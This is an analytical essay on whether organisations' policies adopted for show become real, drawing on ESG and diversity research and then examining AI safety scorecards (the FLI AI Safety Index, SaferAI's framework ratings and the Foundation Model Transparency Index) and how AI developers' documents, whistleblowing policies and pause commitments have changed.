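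A policy adopted for show can also become real by accident. When the Asian office of the development charity TDO began to take the count of beneficiaries seriously, it produced impressive totals for head office but lost much of what it had been good at. Recoupling is therefore not always an improvement, because it makes people follow a policy that may be poor.

These are all studies of organizations where something changed. Researchers have less reason to write about an agency where a ceremonial budget stayed ceremonial for 20 years, so these studies can show how recoupling happens but not how often.

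### Making somebody responsible

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, followed 708 private workplaces in the United States between 1971 and 2002, enough to compare diversity measures that led to change with those that didn't. The researchers surveyed employers about which measures they had adopted and when, then matched the answers to the figures on staff by race, sex and type of job that large employers must file with the federal government. This let them see whether the shares of white women, black women and black men in management rose after an employer adopted a particular measure.

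Training and diversity evaluations had the least effect, and mentoring and networking had only a little more. The broadest gains came when employers made someone responsible for the result, through an affirmative action plan with goals, a diversity committee, or a dedicated staff member. Training and mentoring also worked better at employers that had assigned this responsibility.

A manager can meet a training requirement by attending for a day, but a committee that must explain the figures every year will want to know why, for example, the last eight people promoted were white men, and it can ask.

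The study compared each workplace with itself over time, so permanent differences between good and bad employers can't explain the result, but a change in an employer's attitude could. A new chief executive who cares about diversity might set up a committee and also promote more women, making the committee appear responsible for the promotions. Employers can also change a reported figure by giving people new job titles, although the government form makes this harder than writing a policy.

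The finding doesn't mean raters should give points just for having a diversity manager. In many of these workplaces, the role presumably came with some authority. If ratings rewarded the title, companies would have a reason to give someone the title without the authority.

### What became of 9,130 companies' promises

In the largest study of corporate promises, Bams and van der Kroft reported in 2022 that companies with high ESG ratings had failed to do what they promised. A new version of the paper, dated February 2026, reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. It covers 9,130 non-financial companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022.

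The researchers again separated promises from results, classing more than 150 measures from LSEG's data as either "aspirations" (reporting, policies, protocols and targets) or "performance" (measured outcomes and controversies).

They then had to combine dozens of unlike measures without deciding how many workplace accidents are as bad as a tonne of carbon dioxide. They did this by comparing companies in pairs, within the same industry and year. One company beats another if it does at least as well on every relevant measure and better on at least one. Its score is

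score = number of companies it beats − number of companies that beat it

which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 10. If Tarn has lower emissions and fewer accidents than a competitor, it beats that competitor. If it has lower emissions but more accidents, neither beats the other and the comparison doesn't count. Every company gets one score for aspirations and another for performance.

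The two scores seem to measure different things. The researchers compared them with EPA data on American heavy manufacturers. Companies that released more toxic chemicals had lower performance scores, but aspiration scores were unrelated to releases. Companies that had paid larger environmental fines had higher aspiration scores, and the researchers suggest that a big fine prompts a company to announce new goals.

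The paper tests whether companies kept their promises by comparing current performance with aspirations from each of the previous 15 years. Only aspirations from the latest four years predicted better performance, and the link was stronger for more recent ones. Companies followed through faster on green investments than on cutting emissions, which often means replacing equipment that would have lasted for decades. The researchers found little sign that aspirations led to improvements in business ethics, labour practices, customer welfare or privacy. A whistleblower policy like Tarn's would most naturally fall under business ethics.

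The paper also partly credits investors. It counts investors as sustainable if they have signed the United Nations' Principles for Responsible Investment. These investors bought more of a company's shares when its aspirations rose, regardless of its performance. When their ownership of a company "in transition" rose by a typical amount, its cost of raising money from shareholders fell by about 0.27 percentage points. Its aspirations then rose further, and it obtained about 7% more patents on technology to limit climate change. A patent takes research, so it is better evidence of effort than another policy. But the investors may have been good at picking companies that were about to improve anyway, and the researchers' use of earlier holdings only partly deals with this.

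In the December 2022 version of *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft reversed the earlier version's conclusion. Using data on 7,232 companies up to 2020, they found that companies had not kept their promises even 15 years later. They called the ratings "inflated" and calculated that a portfolio of the best-rated tenth of companies in each industry would have 40% higher emissions than the market as a whole.

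Part of the change is in the interpretation. Both versions found that ratings mostly reflect aspirations. The 2022 version treated this as a sign of inflation, while the 2026 version treats it as a sign that the ratings identify companies in transition. The "in transition" category now covers 74% of the sample because it includes every company in the middle 60% for performance, whether or not it has promised anything. A company that has been average for 20 years and has no plans to change would count as in transition.

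The finding about the latest four years is new and more encouraging than the old result, but it fits poorly with the idea that promises take a long time to keep. If they did, a target from ten years ago should affect today's performance at least as clearly as one from last year. The researchers' explanation is that companies have only recently started to carry out their commitments. Another possible explanation is that companies now tend to announce targets they are already close to meeting, in which case those targets were never just for show. The old and new promises also come from partly different companies. LSEG's data began in 2003 with members of large stock indices and added thousands of smaller companies much later, so only the larger ones have a record going back 15 years.

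Many companies therefore seem to be acting on their recent environmental promises, at least where investors are paying attention. The paper is much weaker evidence that a company that adopted a policy for show in 2010 has since begun to follow it.

### Evasion, muddle and the odds of change

Whether a policy takes hold probably depends on why the company isn't following it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen attributed "faking it" to managers knowing things that outsiders don't, and "muddling through" to conflicting demands and disagreement among managers.

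This suggests that the remedies differ too. An evasive company may start to comply if outsiders can see more, because the advantage of pretending disappears. That does little for a company that is muddling through, because its managers would still disagree about what to do and need someone to choose. At Tarn, head office could tell the other four plants to copy the two that set up a phone line. A muddled company often has something that already works in at least one plant, but an evasive company may have nothing to copy, and the people who would have to order the change are avoiding it.

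Cost matters in either case. According to Hawn and Ioannou, a company's response depends on how important its decision-makers think an issue is and what they expect to gain or lose by acting. The response can be substantive, symbolic or nothing at all. A policy that is cheap to carry out needs only a modest push, but one that requires €3 million of machinery can go unimplemented for a long time even if everyone means well.

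An empty policy has the best chance of becoming real if the company hires people who believe in it, makes one of them accountable for a specific figure, and has critics who keep quoting the promise after the announcement. It is likely to stay empty if outsiders lose interest once it is published, if staff have already learned to ignore it, or if the people who must carry it out stand to lose from it. Tarn's whistleblower policy could work quite well at the plants where the managers have nothing to hide. It will have the most trouble at the plant where the purchasing manager takes kickbacks, especially if he also controls where the posters about it are displayed.

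## What do AI safety scorecards reward?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard for AI developers, covers whistleblowing more thoroughly than the criterion that Tarn's lawyer satisfied in a weekend. It has three whistleblowing indicators (the usual word for criteria on AI scorecards), which assess how much of its policy a company has published, how good the policy is, and whether employees can safely report concerns in practice. Tarn's document would do well on the first and might do passably on the second if the lawyer copied from a good source, but it wouldn't help Tarn on the third.

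The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition of its scorecard grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It has 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from what the companies had published, and added news reports, outside test results and answers to a 35-question survey. Sixteen of the questions were about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

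### Sorting the 37 indicators

Sorting the indicators into Sustainalytics' three classes, using the institute's own definitions, puts 20 in preparedness, nine in disclosure and eight in performance.

| Domain | Preparedness | Disclosure | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 3 | 1 | 0 |
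| Governance and Accountability | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Information Sharing | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 8 |

Four of the performance indicators are results on standard safety tests of a company's models. The others are the company's record of serious incidents, its military work, its treatment of staff who raise concerns, and its lobbying on safety laws.

Some of these indicators are hard to classify. Military work and lobbying are conduct, but nobody measures a result, so a strict count of performance indicators would leave them out and come to six. A generous count would reach 12 by adding watermarking, user privacy, published safety research, and protection against fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. These four could count as performance if a reviewer asks how well each one works instead of whether it exists.

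The preparedness class also mixes easy requirements with hard ones. Eleven of its 20 indicators require a company to run something, build something or change its legal structure. One example is a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people do harm. Such a trial can't be done quickly, and according to the institute, no company had run one for the models in this edition. The other nine indicators require only a text or a signature. Four of them cover safety frameworks, which are developers' published documents on how they will manage severe risks from their models. Of the remaining five, one covers existential safety strategy, one covers the quality of the whistleblowing policy, and three are pledges.

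Most of the disclosure indicators don't require a new practice either, although published research requires someone to do the research first. So a developer could improve its marks on about 17 of the 37 indicators without changing how it builds or tests its models. One of the 17 gives a company some credit for helping its rater by answering the institute's survey. There is a reasonable case for this, since the answers contain information that outsiders can't get elsewhere.

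### Four indicators, a sixth of the score

A count of indicators says little about weight, because the institute averages by domain:

overall score = (sum of the six domain scores) ÷ 6

If a company goes up by one full letter in a domain, say from D to C, its overall score rises by 1/6, or about 0.17. The gain is the same in Safety Frameworks, which has four indicators about a published document, and in Current Harms, which has nine indicators, including all the model tests. If reviewers gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, each one in Safety Frameworks would make up 4.2% of the overall score and each one in Current Harms 1.9%. On the same assumption, preparedness would make up 62% of the score, disclosure 21% and performance 17%.

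Mistral shows how this could work. It has no published safety framework and got an F in that domain. xAI has one and got a D, although the reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the framework names nobody with the authority to make decisions. A document no better than xAI's could raise Mistral's overall score from 0.33 to about 0.50, above DeepSeek's 0.47, even if Mistral didn't test or change any of its models.

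The survey matters less, but it could still change the companies' ranking. Raising one of ten equally weighted indicators in Information Sharing from zero to full marks would add 4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey, finished 0.01 behind Z.ai, which did.

### What reviewers can mark down

In practice the weights aren't equal, because the institute lets each reviewer decide what matters most within a domain. A consultant preparing a gap analysis would therefore have no figure to enter for *w*. Reviewers can also discount weak evidence. Four companies without a safety framework could point only to commitments they had signed, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Two of the four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, still got a D- in that domain instead of an F, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

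Reviewers also gave lower grades when a company's conduct contradicted its policies. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but lowered its grade because the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticizing it. Many of the judges in Edelman's study did not compare policy with conduct in this way.

The 2026 survey also asks companies about their ties to the outside experts who test their models, including whether the companies pay them. From the answers, reviewers could see that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had paid some of their testers. Without that question, reviewers might have given a paid test the same credit as an independent one.

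This discretion makes the grades hard to check. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a company's grade moved because the company changed or because a reviewer's emphasis shifted. The Index also reports OpenAI's score of 2.28 inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

A more serious limit, which the institute acknowledges, is that its staff can't verify what companies tell them and "must assume official reports are truthful". Ratings of American nursing homes had a similar weakness when the homes reported their own staffing, although inspectors visited them once a year. A reviewer can mark down a contradiction only after a journalist, a court or an employee has exposed it. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing, and others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.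 Like a quiet hotline at Tarn, the lack of reports doesn't prove that there was nothing to report.

The institute also warns that companies control what they disclose, so it can be hard to tell poor practice from poor communication. For example, it leaves out spending on protecting models from theft because companies rarely publish that information.

### A rating of the document alone

SaferAI, a non-profit that specializes in AI risk management, rates safety frameworks and nothing else. The Future of Life Institute borrows SaferAI's four headings for its own Safety Frameworks domain, but leaves the grading to its reviewers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. (SaferAI has updated its ratings since, and Anthropic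 replaced the framework in question in February 2026.)

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research and reports on its models. The researchers later narrowed the scope because large companies publish more, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and then dropped. These reasons are fair, but the change also removed most of the evidence about what companies actually do. A company scores 90% on a criterion if its implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature", which is hard to judge from a policy document.

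Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a commitment is present and don't assess its quality. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well for having them. Stelling and colleagues also warn that their method may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and that public assessment may encourage commitments made mainly for reputation. The method could also underrate companies that rely on work that appears in no policy, like that of the retired foreman at Tarn.

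A company could raise its score substantially in a month by adopting provisions its competitors have already published. The researchers calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. It came to 51%, nearly triple the median company's score. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the peer ceiling is 75%. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, so closing that gap would add about 14 points. Only Anthropic documents a post resembling an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit. A company could name an officer and draft an audit clause within a month, but it would take longer to learn whether the officer can stop a product launch.

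The researchers also make this easier than any ESG rater does. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they publish the passage they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Anyone can use these to check the scores, and Tarn gets a free gap analysis that it would otherwise have to pay a consultant for.

But some commitments are legally risky even though they are easy to write. SaferAI gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", so a company can gain points by changing a verb. However, a California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. All 12 companies score below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, presumably because their lawyers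 worry that such a statement could be used against them in court.

SaferAI discloses its own conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that came third with 24%. G42 may have ranked high because expert help made its framework better. But SaferAI is like a rating agency that also advises the companies it rates, and a client would expect SaferAI's advice to suit SaferAI's criteria.

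### Points for publishing

The third scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, comes from researchers at Stanford and other universities. It measures what developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. The average was 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14. One indicator is whether the developer discloses a whistleblower protection policy, which is nearly the criterion Tarn met with its two pages.

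Seven companies wrote their own reports on the 100 indicators, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Companies had four weeks to write a report and could request up to two more. The researchers then sent every company its provisional scores and invited a response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points, more than a quarter of its final score of 66. Most of the changes came from the exchange with companies, though a few came from the researchers making their scoring more consistent.

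The scorecard is meant to make companies publish more, so a company that reveals how much energy it used in training has done what the researchers wanted, and it would be unfair to call that symbolic compliance. Problems arise when someone reads a transparency score as a safety score, or when a company discloses a policy that may be empty. Developers can also earn points for admitting what they don't know. If a developer's cloud provider holds the energy figures, the developer gets the point by saying so and naming the provider. This seems sensible, since the developer can't publish a figure it doesn't have, but readers still don't learn how much energy the developer used.

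Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues conclude that scores depend a good deal on effort. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, because companies with little to hide are more willing to answer 100 questions.

They found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. This also affects the Future of Life Institute's performance indicators, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without being any safer. Even a measured result may therefore partly reflect preparation for the test.

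### Objections and answers

Critics mostly complain that the scorecards reward the wrong things. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, criticized the first Transparency Index in 2023, arguing that its weighting overemphasized things companies could easily address on paper without real change. It also found factual errors and a bias against openly released models, and said the researchers did not engage with reasonable criticism. EleutherAI had an interest in the outcome because it releases open models, but that doesn't make its point about weighting wrong, since an easy indicator counts as much as a hard one when each is worth one point.

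Wan and colleagues partly concede this in the 2025 edition, writing that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful. A developer could once earn a point by vaguely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Although only nine of the old indicators are unchanged, each indicator is still worth one point.

Some companies that declined to take part raised objections, and one told the researchers that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. That is hard to reconcile with the results, because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

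In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral argued that the AI Safety Index penalizes its approach of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said that customers can build in the safeguards they need and that outsiders can scrutinize the models. The objection has some force for a few indicators, because a company can't easily stop people from fine-tuning a model they have downloaded. But a company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

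Axios also pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This matters most where an indicator rewards agreement. For example, one of the pledges calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Whether a company endorses that call does not establish how careful it is. To address concerns about bias, the institute chooses reviewers without conflicts of interest and publishes the evidence they saw. These measures address favouritism towards a company better than they address the outlook that reviewers share with the institute.

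SaferAI's criteria cover practices that it thinks developers should document publicly, so a low score fairly describes the document even when a company does more than it writes down. SaferAI also says it intentionally set the standard above what any company currently does, so companies can't complain about that gap. It took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies have had decades to develop their procedures.

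### Who minds a bad grade?

The Future of Life Institute says the Index is for policymakers and the public, and is meant to create reputational pressure. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article in the business technology publication eWeek, describes it as more useful for judging suppliers' governance than for ranking products, which suggests that companies buying AI services are a third audience. Stelling and colleagues add investors and campaigners, and expect reputation to matter most when a developer is hiring or dealing with regulators.

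A bad grade therefore brings a developer some unflattering headlines, and perhaps an awkward question from a job candidate, a legislator or a customer. It is hard to point to a contract or investment that a developer has lost because of one. ESG ratings are tied more directly to money, because some fund managers' clients look at the headline grade and sustainable investors may lower a company's cost of capital. Nobody has shown that an F from the Future of Life Institute has a similar financial effect.

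Developers' behaviour also suggests that the pressure is weak. Filling in a survey is about the easiest way to improve a score, yet four of the nine companies did not, including xAI, which had answered in previous editions. The number of companies writing reports for the Transparency Index fell from 14 to seven. One that declined said its team was too busy. A company that cared a great deal about its score would probably have found somebody to write the report, although some of these companies may not have taken part because honest answers would have looked worse than none.

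But Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He said more than half of them had taken part, after little or no interest at first. He may know things about those discussions that outsiders don't, but he also has a strong reason to think the survey works.

Wan and colleagues found a pattern that falls between these two views. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle of the Transparency Index. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Secrecy could also explain some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for training data, computing power and other inputs, and a company facing competitors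 and copyright suits may withhold those details whatever its rank.

An AI scorecard may put more pressure on companies than an ESG rating does, for two reasons. Sustainalytics rates so many companies that a poor score is rarely news, while the Future of Life Institute grades only nine, few enough for reporters to name in one article. Regulation also increasingly covers the safety frameworks that scorecards grade. California requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office. A developer that improves its framework to satisfy a regulator will probably gain points from SaferAI as well, so it has more reason to improve the document, though not necessarily the practices it describes.

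The size of the incentive matters because some indicators are much harder to satisfy than others. Mild embarrassment is probably enough to make a company that cares at all about its standing publish something as simple as a whistleblowing policy. But a developer that holds back a flagship model for three months because of a worrying test result could lose customers and its lead over competitors. One more letter grade in Safety Frameworks, worth 0.17 points, is a very small reward for taking that risk.

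## Have AI developers changed their documents or their practice?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024, and six companies appear in all four. If the prospect of a slightly better grade could change how a developer works, some sign of it should be visible by now.

### Grades rose, then slipped

The scores below come from four consecutive editions of the Future of Life Institute's index: *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

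| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
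| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Survey answers | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

For the six companies in every edition, the average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before slipping to 1.63.

Much of the early rise came from changes to the scorecard. After the first edition, the institute cut the indicators from 42 to 33 and rebuilt the transparency domain almost from scratch. For example, it moved lobbying to another domain and added an indicator on whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its model. Anthropic's transparency grade rose from a D+ to an A- in seven months. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total, so this accounts for at least 0.33 of the 0.51 points that Anthropic gained overall. Google DeepMind rose from a D to a B in the same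 domain, which was worth more than its whole overall gain, so its combined score in the other five domains must have fallen.

The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. Seven of the eight companies included in both scored lower in July 2026, although the top three each lost less than a tenth of a point. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military work, may have led reviewers to mark companies down for things they were already doing.

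Small changes in a score may not reflect any change in a company's documents or practice. DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, and it seems unlikely that the company improved and then got worse that quickly. The institute also changes some of its reviewers between editions. OpenAI's safety framework has not changed since April 2025, but it got a C in July 2025 and a C+ in December. xAI's framework, dated August 2025, got a D+ in December 2025 and a D the following July.

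Comparing two domains is more informative. Safety Frameworks covers published documents, while Risk Assessment covers the dangerous-capability tests that companies have run, excluding those they have only promised.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, Dec 2024 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 | Risk Assessment, Dec 2024 | Risk Assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- | C+ | C+ |
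| OpenAI | D- | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | C | C | C+ |

Over 19 months, the three leaders gained four or five grade steps for their documents (a step is a third of a letter) and at most one for their testing. This is roughly what symbolic compliance would look like, but there are other possible explanations. The institute also reorganized the Safety Frameworks domain in 2025. Models have become far more capable, so reviewers may now expect better tests for the same C+, and a flat grade could hide some real progress.

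AI developers seem to have cut back on human uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people do harm. In 2024, reviewers singled out OpenAI's studies. In July 2025, they praised Anthropic as the only company to have run one on its flagship model. By July 2026, no company had run one for the models under review.

### Answering the survey

The growth in survey participation is the change most likely to be due to the scorecard, because no law requires a company to answer a non-profit's questions. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute sent out 85 questions, and only xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) engaged with them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta replied with links to what they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute then cut the survey to 34 questions. OpenAI answered in July 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Meta in 2026.

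Embarrassment may have helped persuade Meta to answer the survey. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported Max Tegmark's comment that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that still didn't respond. Meta answered the next survey. But it had also reshuffled the leadership of its AI work, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk afterwards, so it might have answered anyway.

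xAI went the other way. It had responded to all three earlier surveys but not to the one that the institute sent in April 2026. SpaceX had bought xAI about eleven weeks before, and the new owners may have had other priorities, though this is a guess. xAI's grade for Information Sharing fell from a C to a D. The missing survey can explain only part of that, since it is one of ten indicators in the domain.

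The institute has an interest in reporting that companies take notice of it. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the December 2025 survey "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered the previous survey, so only the total of five was new. Tegmark later told Axios that participation "shows that they care", though it shows only that they were willing to answer the survey.

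A company can disclose information in a survey without changing anything else, but the disclosure can still be worth having when it is unflattering. OpenAI was the only developer to reveal how the timing of outside testing related to its own use of a model. It admitted that outsiders finished their tests only after "some period of broad internal use", which its safety framework did not disclose.

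### Who published a whistleblowing policy

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after journalists reported that it made departing staff sign highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so it was responding more to press coverage than to a scorecard.

The Future of Life Institute then advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their policies, and listed this among the ways they could raise their scores with "relatively modest effort". A year later, only Anthropic had done it. Google DeepMind and Meta described their policies in the survey but did not publish them in full. xAI had described its policy in an earlier survey and published nothing. This is a rather poor response, since the policies already existed and publishing them would have taken little work.

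Anthropic's whistleblowing policy may also be a response to a law rather than to ratings. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids the largest AI developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires these companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and had a public policy by February 2026. OpenAI revised its own policy in January 2026.

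The law doesn't require a company to publish the policy, though. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, since it lists publication on the company's website as one way to make a policy available to staff. Judging by the dates, the law probably explains some of what is in the policies, but I think the scorecard and the European code better explain why Anthropic made its policy public.

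The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of these whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each out of 10, and averaged the scores in five groups. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while xAI got 1.0 and the others less. The leaders do well on what a policy promises, such as several ways to report and a ban on retaliation, but badly on the items closest to practice. No company got any points for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, measuring whether its system works, or having an outsider certify it. Microsoft and Siemens publish annual figures on their whistleblowing systems, so this standard is possible to meet.

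A company can also follow a practice that its score doesn't reflect. Anthropic and Meta both scored zero on whether they tell a whistleblower within three months what has happened to the report, although California requires monthly updates in the cases its law covers. Either company may be sending these updates without mentioning them in the documents that the institute saw.

### Meta and the memoir

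Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote the memoir *Careless People*. Meta claimed that the book broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling now bars her from promoting it or disparaging the company, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

Meta's whistleblowing policy got full marks for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation and for keeping a whistleblower's identity confidential. But it got zero for whether it explicitly states that non-disparagement agreements can't stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic and Google each got 9 for this, and OpenAI got 7.

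The case is a slightly unusual example of decoupling, because Meta's policy did not promise to release people from such agreements. One could also argue in Meta's defence that a memoir is different from a report about a dangerous model, and that the company's rules on reporting AI risks are still under development. That distinction may not reassure a Meta engineer who is deciding whether to speak up.

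Meta's policy score on the scorecard would rise from 4.7 to 5.0 if it added the missing sentence and got full marks for it, even if it kept enforcing the agreement with Wynn-Williams. The reviewers counted her case against Meta when they graded its governance, but that grade still rose from a D to a D+ between the last two editions.

Track records are harder to judge at other companies because outsiders may not know who was right in a dispute. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, and gave sexual discrimination as its reason. A Google sales employee complained of retaliation for whistleblowing, but a London tribunal dismissed her claims.

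### Safety frameworks written for regulators

All six companies in the December 2024 edition had promised at an AI summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by then. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. Z.ai still hadn't published one by July 2026, more than two years after the summit.

The newer frameworks are longer, and their wording suggests that regulation is the main reason. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026, alongside the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy it has had since 2023. The compliance framework covers harms that include more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, the figures used in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which are in the European code but not in Anthropic's voluntary policy.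 Google DeepMind has also added manipulation to its framework, but Meta, which had not signed the code as of December 2025, has not added it.

If the scorecards were driving these revisions, companies would probably adopt the changes that reviewers keep requesting. Reviewers have complained since the first edition that thresholds are vague, and most still are. Google DeepMind's latest framework names no executive risk officer and describes no audit. Anthropic now promises a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures, which would count in its favor on a scorecard, but Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. The laws and the scorecards draw on many of the same ideas, so it is often impossible to tell which a company was responding to.

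A company can lengthen its framework and also change its practice. Reviewers found that Meta had done more internal and external testing of its models, and the company gave outside evaluators access to its Muse Spark model before release. It also pays people who find certain catastrophic risks in its systems. Meta was the only company whose overall score rose in July 2026, and some of that gain seems to reflect changes in its practice as well as its documents.

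### xAI's thresholds

xAI is one of the few developers that put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. Its framework defines a catastrophic event as one with a foreseeable, non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It also sets numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control over a model. To check the biological and chemical risks, xAI uses a set of questions on both subjects that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

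The framework doesn't tie a breach of a threshold to any particular safeguard or specify who then decides whether to release the model. It mentions restricting some functions to trusted users and shutting systems down in an emergency, but it also allows that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Reviewers concluded that the thresholds were in effect non-binding.

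It would be hard for xAI to violate such a framework. If a model exceeded the limit and xAI released it anyway, the company could say that it had weighed the benefits. Because the framework permits almost any practice, measures of decoupling that count broken promises would not capture this case.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the publication of this framework as progress but urged xAI to add responsibilities and procedures for acting on warnings. Seven months later, it listed no progress at xAI. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, which suggests that the gap is in xAI's practice as well as in its document.

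California's law may put some pressure on large developers. It requires them to describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and to comply with what they publish. A company could still meet the first requirement with a sentence about weighing benefits against risks.

### Taking back the promise to pause

Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges in their frameworks to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold.

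Anthropic's voluntary policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it replaces some firm commitments with public goals. The company may also consider how its risks compare with those of its competitors. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

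Since April 2025, OpenAI has similarly allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' systems, provided that it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its own safeguards remain more protective than theirs. Reviewers wrote that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had also backslid, but they gave fewer details about these two cases.

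The reason, judging from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, appears to be competition. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, someone still builds the dangerous model and the pause achieves little. Both companies have since endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing together, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

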